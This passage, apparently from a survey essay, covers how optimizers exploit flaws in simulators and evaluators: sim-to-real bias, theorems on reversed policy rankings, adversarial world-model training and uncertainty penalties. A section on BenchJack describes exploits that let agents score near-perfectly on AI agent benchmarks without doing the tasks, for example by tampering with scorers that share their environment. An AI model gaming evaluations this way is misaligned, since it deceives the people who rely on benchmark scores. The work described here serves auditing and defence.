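Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reasoning to robot training. They assume that designers don't know the exact masses, friction coefficients and delays of the real robot, but can describe a range of plausible values. Each draw ξ from that range gives one simulator. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all the simulators in the range, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over the n simulators that the designers actually draw for training. The simulation optimization bias is

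b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all policies θ and E is the average over possible draws. The first term is the score that training reports, and the second is the best average score that any policy can really get.

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, because the maximum is a convex function. In any draw, the top score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy θ, so the average top score over draws is at least E[Ĵₙ(θ)], which equals J(θ) because the draws are unbiased. This holds for every θ, including the one with the highest J.

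A small example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. A shuffling gait scores 10 on a slippery floor and 4 on a rough one, and a striding gait does the reverse, so both average 7. If designers train in one randomly drawn simulator, the optimizer picks the gait that suits that floor and scores 10, which is a bias of 3 above the average. With two draws, the chosen gait scores 10 if the floors match and 7 if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the expected score is 8.5 and the bias falls to 1.5. With 100 draws, the bias is about 0.24.

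Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows, on average, as the number of simulators rises. The bias measures only the error from drawing too few simulators. It could be zero even if every simulator in the range treats the foot as a point and the policy can exploit that in all of them.

They also tried policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Policies trained across many simulators transferred in most cases. The failures fit the theory, but they don't show that the policies had exploited particular errors, because a policy trained on only one set of masses and delays may simply be fragile.

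### A theorem about rankings

The arguments so far depend on how the errors are distributed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a paper from May 2026, makes no assumption about the distribution. It examines whether the simulator and the target can avoid ranking any two policies in opposite orders.

Let J(π) be the true value of policy π, and let J′(π) be its value in the simulator. Each is an expected total of rewards in which later rewards count for less. The paper calls the simulator exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

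J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

An optimizer that moves from π to π′ would look successful in the simulator while making things worse in the target.

Suppose that neither the simulator nor the target gives every policy the same value, and that the two do not rank all policies identically. The theorem states that any set of policies that contains an open subset then also contains a reversed pair. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

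The proof depends on which small changes to a policy raise its value. Suppose raising one probability by a tiny unit adds 2 to the value in both the target and the simulator, while raising another by the same unit adds 1 in the target but 1.2 in the simulator. Lowering the first by 1.1 units and raising the second by 2 then adds 0.2 in the simulator and subtracts 0.2 in the target, which gives a reversed pair. Such a combination exists wherever the direction of steepest improvement differs between the target and the simulator. If the directions match throughout the open subset, they match everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, and functions of that kind can't match in one region and differ elsewhere. The rankings would then be identical everywhere, which the theorem's second condition rules out.

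Without a reversed pair, two rankings could differ only in their ties, where one separates policies that the other treats as equal. The theorem rules this out, so rankings that differ must order at least one pair of policies in opposite ways. A simulator with errors can still be safe in this sense if it preserves the whole ranking, but designers have no obvious way to ensure that.

The paper shows that reversed pairs exist among policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, however small, and among nearly deterministic policies, so they aren't limited to bad policies that an optimizer would discard. If designers measure that distance in the target, the harm is limited, because two policies within 0.1 of the best possible value can't differ by more than 0.1. But designers can usually measure it only in the simulator, and two policies with nearly equal scores there may have very different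 values in the target.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result about rewards. They held the rules of the environment fixed and called a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions ranked some two policies in opposite orders. Their theorem shows that hackability is also unavoidable on any set of policies with an open subset, and the 2026 paper derives it as a special case of its own. But they also showed that for a finite list of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, any true reward has a different, non-trivial reward that never reverses the order of two policies on the list.

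No such guarantee holds for simulators. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, which designers can scale or negate freely. Transition probabilities must lie between zero and one and add up to one, and they affect the value nonlinearly. The paper's counterexample is a two-state task with three policies. Whatever the transition probabilities are, one policy earns every reward, one earns none and one falls in between. The guarantee fails there because every possible simulator ranks the policies correctly, leaving no different ranking to find, so the counterexample doesn't show that a short list of policies is dangerous.

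The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas the positions and speeds of a robot like Cassie are continuous. It also assumes a set of policies in which every probability can vary separately. A neural network with fewer adjustable numbers than the task has states can't vary them all that way, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the policies it can produce. The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists; the two policies may differ by a trivial amount, and an optimizer may never come near either. The paper says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety in practice.

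### The safe horizon

The paper answers its own theorem by asking when large reversals are impossible. Let e be the largest reversal that designers will tolerate. A reversal counts as larger than e only if the simulator prefers one policy by more than e and the target prefers the other by more than e. Let d be the worst one-step error, which is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, in any state and for any action. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than e can occur as long as the planning horizon is at most

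H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2

The horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. It equals 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. For e = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√d. A worst error of d = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and d = 0.0001 gives 101. Making the simulator 100 times more accurate therefore lengthens the safe horizon only about tenfold. A safe horizon of 1,000 steps would need a worst error of about one in a million.

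The paper proves that the bound is tight, using a task in which a robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards. In the target, the left action is safe and the right action causes a fall with probability d. The simulator has the two actions swapped. With d = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, always going left is worth 11 in the target and 10 in the simulator, while always going right is worth 10 in the target and 11 in the simulator. The better policy in each environment therefore leads by exactly 1.

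Most simulators' errors do less damage than the worst case. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in four small examples at a horizon of 10. In the worst example, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52. In another, the largest reversal was 0.66 and the bound was 8.79. The other two had no reversals. A simulator can therefore be usable well beyond its safe horizon, but designers can't use the formula to identify which simulators are.

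The guarantee also allows the policy that scores best in the simulator to fall short of the truly best one by up to 2e. The proof shows only that no policy's simulated value is off by more than e, so the first policy's score could be e too high and the second's e too low. At a horizon of 11 with e = 1, that is a loss of up to 2 out of a maximum of 11.

The harder problem is d, because designers' tests measure the average error in the states they visit, while the formula uses the worst error in any state. One bug that always sends the robot to the wrong state makes d equal to 1, and the safe horizon for e = 1 drops to two steps. Ordinary inaccuracy can also make d equal to 1. If the simulator and the target both move the robot to a definite next position, and the two positions differ by a millimetre, the simulator has put all its probability on the wrong state. The formula suits world models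 that predict probabilities over a modest number of states better than it suits the physics engines that Acosta and colleagues tested. For those engines, it mainly supports the rule of thumb behind methods that shorten planning, that a less accurate simulator is safe to plan in for fewer steps.

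## The view that optimizers should be used to find flaws, which are then repaired

Designers can rarely measure a simulator's worst error, but a strong search often finds it. On this view, the optimizer is the best tester available. When a policy exploits a flaw, the designers can see what it does, repair the simulator and run the search again, as was done successfully with Sims's creatures.

Much of the argument for this view is that an optimizer tends to find the flaws that add most to the score first, whereas random testing misses rare flaws, however much a policy could gain from them. Suppose the best gait that exploits no flaws covers ten metres, and a simulator has three flaws that would add nine metres, three metres and ten centimetres. If the search exploits them in that order, two repairs leave a simulator in which no policy can gain more than ten centimetres from a flaw. Designers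 don't need to find the harmless errors that remain, even if there are thousands.

The loop also keeps the tests relevant, because designers check each finished policy in the states it visits. When the next search leads to different states, designers check the new policy there.

This approach works only if repairs remove flaws faster than they create them, and if the flaws an optimizer can exploit eventually run out. The physicists with the carbon model gave up while it still had exploitable flaws.

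### A game between the model and the policy

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) turns the loop into a method for training world models. Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state as accurately as possible on average over recorded data. Dann and colleagues object that a model can be 99 per cent accurate and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy can learn to make that transition again and again.

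They would instead choose the model that minimizes

max over π of |J(π) − J′(π)|

where J(π) is again the true value of policy π and J′(π) is its value in the model. This sets up a game between two players. An adversary picks the policy for which the two values differ most, and a model player adjusts the model to shrink the difference. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the adversary also looks for policies that the model undervalues. It could therefore find the floor that is too slippery for long strides, which an ordinary optimizer avoids.

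The formula doesn't count errors that have no effect on any policy's value. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. Nobody can predict the next image on the screen, and a model that uses its capacity to try may get more important things wrong. A model that leaves the television out can be perfect by their measure.

If the model player learns well over many rounds, the average gap on the adversary's policies provably falls to a level that depends on the best model in the family the designers chose. If every model in that family treats the robot's foot as a point, the gap may never close.

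### Paying a policy to find errors

Searching every possible policy for the largest gap sounds hopeless, but Dann and colleagues show that designers can use ordinary reinforcement learning for it. Suppose a policy runs in the target, and at each step the designers compare the true next state with the one the model predicts. Let w(s, a) be the distance between the two after action a in state s. (If outcomes are random, w is the average distance by which the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the true ones.)

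The gap between J(π) and J′(π) is a sum of contributions from single steps. Each contribution is the difference between what the policy can expect to earn from the true next state and from the predicted one. If two states a distance of 1 apart never differ in value by more than L, then a step contributes at most L·w, and

|J(π) − J′(π)| ≤ γ·L·Σ d(s, a)·w(s, a)

Here γ is the discount factor, and d(s, a) is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. The sum on the right equals the total reward π would earn in the target if the reward at each step were w instead of the task's usual reward. Designers can therefore search for the worst policy by rewarding a learning agent for the model's one-step errors.

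In the jammed-ankle example, an ordinary walk would earn an error reward of one centimetre and the jammed shuffle would earn nine metres, so an agent maximizing this reward would learn to jam its ankle.

Measuring error as a distance also avoids a weakness of the safe-horizon formula, which treats a prediction that is off by a millimetre as completely wrong. But the bound is useful only when L is modest, and L is very large if a millimetre can determine whether the robot falls.

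Dann and colleagues call their result a duality, though the theorem gives only an upper bound. If a model moves the robot a centimetre too far at one step and a centimetre too little at the next, the errors cancel, but the agent still earns two centimetres of reward. It can also earn reward from a badly predicted television screen. A high total therefore doesn't prove that a policy could exploit the model. A low total rules out a large gap if no policy could earn more, but a training run shows only the highest total it reached.

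### What the experiments measured

In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a plane through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. The first data came from a random policy and didn't cover the gap well, so the model predicted the wind badly. A separate neural network, called the critic, learned to tell real next states from predicted ones and so estimated where the model was wrong. It picked out the wall and the windy gap, the next rounds collected data there, and the final model reproduced the wind.

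The main accuracy test used five simulated control tasks, with between 3 and 23 numbers in the state. Each task has sensitive regions where the motion changes abruptly, for example when a foot hits the ground or a joint reaches its limit. Dann and colleagues started with data that under-represented these regions. They compared their method with standard predictive training on that starting data, and tested both across the whole range of states and actions. The errors were as follows:

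| Task | Sensitive regions, standard | Sensitive regions, game | Average, standard | Average, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

In the sensitive regions, the game's error was 1.5 to 2.2 times lower. On the pendulum its average error was higher, which Dann and colleagues attribute to the model losing accuracy in easy regions in exchange for accuracy in the critical ones. The comparison favours the game, though, because only the game could collect new data from any state, so some of the gain may come from having more data in the sensitive regions.

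In a fairer experiment, both methods got a million steps in the target, but the game's data came from an error-seeking policy and the baseline's from a policy that pursued the task's reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the resulting models. Policies trained in the game's models came close to the best possible score in the target on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's models failed on three. They fitted the game's final model with ordinary predictive training on the data the game had collected, so the advantage seems to come mainly from where the error-seeking policy went, as expected on the find-and-repair view. The target was itself a MuJoCo simulation, so the result doesn't show how the method would do on a real machine.

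### Data from wherever the adversary goes

The error reward requires the true next state, so designers need data from the target for every state the adversary visits. To learn that the simulator models a jammed ankle incorrectly, engineers have to jam a real one. This is easy when the experiment is tossing a cube onto a table, but Feldt could hardly have tested each of his braking controllers on a real aircraft carrier. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes designers can sample the real environment freely. They argue that the extra computation is worthwhile when real data are scarce, because the method aims each sample at a weakness in the model.

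In practice they also restrict the adversary by adding some of the task's own reward to the error reward. Otherwise it might explore the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over, which would waste data on states that competent policies avoid. But the task reward comes from the target, where a policy that exploits a flaw may earn very little. The restriction may therefore steer the adversary away from some of the policies that an optimizer would find when it trains only in the simulator.

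### An automated auditor for benchmarks

Flaws are often easier to recognize in an evaluation environment than in a physics engine. If an agent gets full marks without doing the task, the scoring is wrong, and no one needs real-world measurements to confirm it.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to audit benchmarks for other AI agents. These benchmarks set tasks such as repairing software or using a website, and score the results automatically. Unlike Sims's evolution, which used only the score, BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code and maps where the scorer relies on something the agent controls. It then lists suspected flaws, builds an exploit and improves it by running the benchmark. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to an agent in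 a normal run.

Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks, with between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90 per cent because the tasks were more varied. The ten working exploits are stronger evidence than the count of 219, which includes flaws that may not be exploitable on their own.

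Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The two most damaging are isolation failures, where the agent and the scorer share an environment, and misplaced trust, where the scorer accepts results that the agent could have altered. One or both of these were the major flaws in six of the ten benchmarks. Other classes include answers that the agent can access and text matching that is too loose.

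Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The many single-task flaws barely changed the overall score, while one general flaw could make almost every task exploitable. This resembles the earlier case of rare but large errors.

### Patching and auditing again

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark, using BenchJack's exploit and its list of flaws. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. A designer who reran only those exploits would have concluded that the patches had succeeded.

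But when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks again, it found new exploits. Only four patches had more than halved the share of tasks that an exploit could pass without doing them. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable.

Wang and colleagues put the four benchmarks that improved most (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) through three rounds of patching, with a new audit after each. The hackable share fell every time and ended below 10 per cent on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They had chosen these benchmarks because the first patches worked well on them, so the results show how well the loop can work in favourable cases.

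The hackable share also doesn't measure whether legitimate solutions still pass. A patch that made the scorer reject every submission would bring the share to zero, so designers need to check this separately.

### Flaws that are design choices

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of benchmarks to their original designs. The benchmarks that stayed secure after patching isolated the agent well, scored its work by fixed rules and accepted only structured output. In some of the others, the agent and the scorer ran in the same process. Wang and colleagues describe the flaws in these riskier designs as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

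A patch can block one way of tampering with a scorer, but an agent running in the same process as the scorer still has access to it and may be able to tamper with the patch too. To remove the flaw, designers have to move the scorer somewhere the agent can't reach, which means rebuilding the benchmark.

Physics simulators have similar limits. No choice of friction coefficient will let the simulated Cassie's point feet resist twisting. Designers need a different contact model, which may make the simulator slower. They could patch the carbon model to forbid atoms from sharing a point, but the patch could not make the model accurate for all the other strange arrangements that a search might try. In the game between model and policy, the model is similarly limited to the family that the designers chose at the start.

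### What a clean audit means

BenchJack found no exploits in WebArena and OSWorld, but there may still be some that it could not find. Wang and colleagues also used Claude Code as both auditor and patcher. If Claude Code tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, the auditor won't report it and the patcher is unlikely to fix it by chance.

Suppose designers think a patched benchmark is as likely to have an exploit as not, and that the auditor would find an existing exploit four times out of five. After one clean audit, the chance that an exploit remains is one in six. If each audit misses exploits independently, a second clean audit lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. But if the auditor overlooks the same exploits every time, repeating the audit leaves the chance at one in six.

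Defenders of the method can reply that this is a reason to use several auditors. Designers could alternate between AI systems from different companies and bring in human specialists, much as Brady and colleagues recommended for human testers. A clean audit is also some evidence that a benchmark is sound when nearly every benchmark fails its first audit. An optimizer that is no more capable than the auditor and looks in the same places will probably find no flaws either, though a stronger one might find some.

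### The rising cost of the next bug

Another reply is that flaws get harder to find, for attackers as well as defenders. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to study how many more bugs a fuzzer finds when it has more machines. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. But to find more bugs in the same time, the number of machines had to be multiplied by the same factor for each additional batch of a fixed size.

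Reid (2020), in notes also titled *Fuzzing*, quotes their comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first cards are easy to find and each new one takes longer. This pattern agrees with the formula from Brady and colleagues, in which the number of bugs removed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Code coverage seems to behave similarly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which coverage grew roughly logarithmically.

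Böhme and Falk apply this to security with an imaginary case in which Google's fuzzers, run for a month on 25,000 machines, no longer find new bugs. The company runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more.

This is much better for defenders than Anderson's example, in which a defender who did far more testing than the attacker still had little chance of catching the attacker's one bug. Anderson assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, so the attacker's bug could be any of them. In Böhme and Falk's data, some bugs are far easier to find than others, so a defender who tests more than the attacker has already fixed most of the bugs the attacker could find with little testing.

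The law holds only if both sides use the same fuzzer. A different search method may easily find bugs that were nearly impossible to find with the first. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models this possibility and concludes that more creative searchers would probably keep finding vulnerabilities rather than exhaust them. The evidence for the law also comes from a much smaller scale than the Google example. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the times in their recorded runs, and their vulnerability data go up to the equivalent of 256 machines.

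There is also some contrary evidence about speed. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that its parallel fuzzer sped up by more than the number of machines would predict, and suggests that this might threaten the law. The fuzzing experiments don't show how fast returns fall for an optimizer whose reward rises gradually as it approaches a flaw, as the reward did for Sims's swimmers.

### When to stop

BenchJack's loop stops when the auditor can no longer build a working exploit, or when the remaining flaws need a redesign. A software company has to decide when further testing is no longer worth the money. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of fuzzing, including machines, staff and handling each bug, with the cost of patching vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have prevented. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) adds that returns diminish, so a company finds bugs faster by spreading its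 effort over many programs than by fuzzing one deeply.

This makes sense for a company with many products, since a bug deep in one of them may never cause trouble. It is poor guidance for designers about to train a policy in a single simulator, because training will search that simulator deeply even if they have not. If an audit used 1 per cent of the search effort that training will use, and Böhme and Falk's law applied, training would find about as many new flaws as the last hundredfold increase in auditing did. Designers should therefore search at least as hard in the audit as they will in training, and with similar methods.

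Designers can also continue the audit during training by regularly running the current policy in the target and comparing its score there with its simulated score. If the simulated score keeps rising while the target score doesn't, the search has probably found another flaw. This check works even if nobody knows what the flaw is, but it again requires access to the target.

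## The view that the optimizer should be kept where the simulator is reliable

Finding and repairing flaws takes fresh data from the target, which designers can't always get. A hospital can't give patients strange doses of a drug just to correct a model. Designers can instead accept the simulator's flaws and limit the search to policies whose simulated scores are likely to be right. Researchers developed most methods for doing this for world models, which tend to be accurate near the data they learned from and unreliable elsewhere.

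### A shooting game inside a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left or right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

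The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary program then adjusted the 1,088 numbers of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the world model. The controller played the real game only after this training.

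In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements put it out. This is impossible in the real game. The controller received the world model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

Their remedy was to add noise. The world model gives probabilities for several possible next moments, such as one where a monster shoots and one where it doesn't, and then draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), gives the same scores for each setting:

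| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored nearly perfectly in the model but no better than random play in the real game. The cause was simpler than in the fireball trick, because with so little randomness the model never switched to the outcomes in which monsters shoot, whatever the agent did. Every policy survived, so the search did not select for dodging.

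Raising the temperature lowered the score in the model because fireballs appeared and moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. The noise also made tricks less reliable, since the model no longer responded to the same movement in the same way each time. Dodging still worked, both in the model and in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model because the real game was easier. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the agent learned a more cautious policy, which scored lower in the real game than the one learned at 1.15.

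The policy solved the real game even though nobody had repaired the model, which couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. This is good evidence that a wrong simulator can be useful if designers limit what the search can gain from its errors. But the right amount of noise wasn't obvious from scores inside the model, which were highest at the lowest temperature. Designers had to test policies in the real game to find that a temperature of 1.15 was best.

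### Short runs from real states

Designers can also limit how long a policy runs in the model. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so errors build up, and a long run can carry the policy far from any recorded state. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed a method that uses only short runs. The program runs the current policy in the target and stores the states it visits. It trains several models on these data, picks stored states at random, and runs the policy in the models for k steps from each state. It then uses the simulated steps to improve the policy and starts again. The policy can still learn to plan far ahead, because the program also learns to estimate the total reward that follows each state.

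With k = 5, no simulated run can contain 900 steps with a jammed ankle. The reward estimate could still be too high where a flaw lies within five steps of a real state. But if the policy learned to jam its ankle there, it would also do so on the next real run, and the recorded outcome would help correct the model. The method therefore depends on fresh data as well as short runs.

Janner and colleagues first tried to derive the best run length from theory. Their bound limits how far the policy's true value can fall below its simulated value. It depends on a, the most that the policy's action probabilities have changed in any state since the data were collected, and on m, the model's average one-step error on those data. Lengthening the runs from k to k + 1 steps tightens the bound by γᵏ·a and loosens it by m + 2a, apart from a common factor. The loosening is always at least twice the tightening,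 so the bound is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

The 2a comes from assuming the worst about the model in states that only the new policy reaches. Janner and colleagues measured the error there and found that it grew more slowly with policy change when the model had learned from more data. If m′ is the model's error under the new policy, an extra step is worthwhile if m′ is less than γᵏ·a. With γ = 0.99 and m′ half of a, the best length would be 69 steps.

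In their experiments, much shorter runs worked best. The target was itself a physics simulator, with tasks of 1,000 steps. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15 during training, though 1-step runs kept much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough to use for 200 steps, but runs that long produced worse policies, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps in the target to match the performance of a standard model-free method after 3 million.

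Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation directly by comparing a trained policy's rewards in the model and in the target. For the hopping robot, the two were highly correlated. Across all tasks, rewards in the model tended to be lower than the real ones, whereas the optimizer's curse would make them higher. This suggests that short runs prevented most of the exploitation, at least in these tasks.

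Later methods vary the length of simulated runs from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the planning horizon for each state according to how much error builds up around it, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the runs to where the model seems reliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the original method and recommends mixing in real data to correct for the model's bias, even when simulated steps outnumber real ones by 5 or 20 to 1.

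### Penalties for uncertainty

When designers have only a fixed set of records, they can't rely on the next real run to correct the model. Two papers from 2020 deal with this by discouraging the policy from going where the model is uncertain. Both use an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same records but with different random starting settings or different samples of those records. The models' predictions usually agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little.

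*MOReL* (2020) measures the distance between the next states that each pair of models predicts. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, the method treats that state and action as unknown. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a simulated run that reaches an unknown state and action moves to a "HALT" state, which has a very negative reward and which the run can never leave.

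*MOPO* (2020) instead subtracts a penalty from the reward r at each step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The original method sets u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers tried other measures of uncertainty from the ensemble. If U(π) is the total of u over the steps that policy π takes in the model, its penalized score is

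J̃(π) = J′(π) − λ·U(π)

Suppose an ensemble has learned from recordings of ordinary walking. It predicts that a walk will cover 10 metres in 1,000 steps and that a shuffle with a jammed ankle will cover 14. The models differ by an average of one millimetre per step for the walk and one centimetre for the shuffle. If designers use this disagreement as u, the scores in metres are as follows:

| Gait | Simulated distance | U | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
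|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 10 | 1 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Jammed shuffle | 14 | 10 | 12 | 4 |

The optimizer chooses the shuffle when λ is below about 0.44 and the walk above that. Under the stopping rule, a threshold of half a centimetre would end the shuffle almost as soon as the ankle jammed.

The penalty comes with a guarantee if it is large enough. Suppose that, for every policy, λ·U(π) is at least as large as the gap between the policy's simulated value and its true value. Then the chosen policy's true value is at least its penalized score, which is at least as high as any rival's penalized score. A rival's penalized score can be at most 2λ·U below its true value. The chosen policy π̂ therefore satisfies

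J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ·U(π)

for every rival π. It does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is reliable.

This approach is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the same kind of penalty with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and applies it to real robots. The policy trains on steps predicted by a world model, and the penalty for each step increases with the uncertainty of the prediction.

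### Planning less far ahead

Designers can also restrict a search by making the optimizer give less weight to future rewards. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this can help by comparing planning to fitting a curve. A very flexible curve fitted to ten data points will follow the noise in them and predict new points badly. Similarly, an optimizer with many policies to choose from can find one that fits the random errors in a model estimated from few records.

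To measure this flexibility, they fix the rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0), exactly one policy qualifies unless there are ties. As γ rises, more policies qualify and none drop out. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies qualify when γ is close enough to 1, provided some state offers less than the highest reward.

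Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true discount factor is γ₀, and the optimizer plans with a smaller γ. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost is at most

(γ₀ − γ)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²]·√[ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)]

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that qualify at γ, and n is the number of samples for each state and action. The first term is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the cost of overfitting, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Scarce data therefore favour a shorter horizon.

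The bound is too loose to pick a value of γ. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the first term alone is 98, while the most any policy can earn is 100. The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 short recordings. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which means a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

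They found a similar pattern when the simulator was accurate but the planner could sample only a limited number of possible futures. The best planning depth grew as they raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 100,000. They also showed that designers can choose γ without new data from the target by learning a policy from part of the records, scoring it in a model built from the rest, and keeping the γ whose policy scores best. In the random tasks, this method came close to the best fixed γ at each data size.

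Jiang and colleagues study random errors that shrink with more data, as in Muratore's simulation optimization bias, so their results don't directly cover a coding bug. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the same advice to other kinds of error with its safe horizon. But a short horizon doesn't help against a flaw that increases the reward immediately. If jamming the ankle gains a centimetre at every step, even an optimizer that plans one step ahead will do it.

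### Models that agree and are wrong

A more basic weakness of uncertainty penalties is that they rely on an estimate of the model's error. Ideally the penalty would match the true error, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this without knowing how the target really behaves. An ensemble can report low uncertainty even when its error is large, because its members learn from the same records and usually have the same design, so they can make the same mistakes.

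Comparing simulators from different makers helps only partly. It would reveal the uncertainty about friction, where Drake and Bullet differed, but not the error in the point feet, which Drake and MuJoCo shared.

The optimizer can also exploit errors in the penalty, because the penalized score is still an estimate. A policy now wins if the model overestimates its value and the ensemble underestimates that error. In the earlier example of a million policies, about 100 triggered a bug worth 100 points. If a penalty caught 99 of them, the remaining one would still win easily.

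Defenders of restriction can reply that the methods work better together. Short runs keep the policy near real states even where the models wrongly agree. Designers can also hold back some recordings and check whether disagreement between the models predicts error. These precautions are good, but the held-back recordings come from the same region as the rest, so the check is weakest in the unfamiliar states that the search may reach. Ha and Schmidhuber thought uncertainty estimates help somewhat but don't fully solve the problem. The guarantee for penalized scores has the same limit, since it fails if the penalty is too small for even one policy that the optimizer can find.

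### Good policies that the search gives up

Restricting the optimizer also excludes some policies that would have worked. Suppose the second gait in the table were a run instead of a shuffle, and the real robot could run 14 metres. If the recordings contain only walking, the models' predictions might differ as much for the run as they did for the shuffle, and with λ = 1 the optimizer would still choose the walk. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because 2λ·U is 20 metres for the run.

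A restricted search may even miss good behaviour that is in the data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert performance when the dataset includes it. In theory, though, a well-chosen penalty should lead only to safe improvements on the policy that produced the records.

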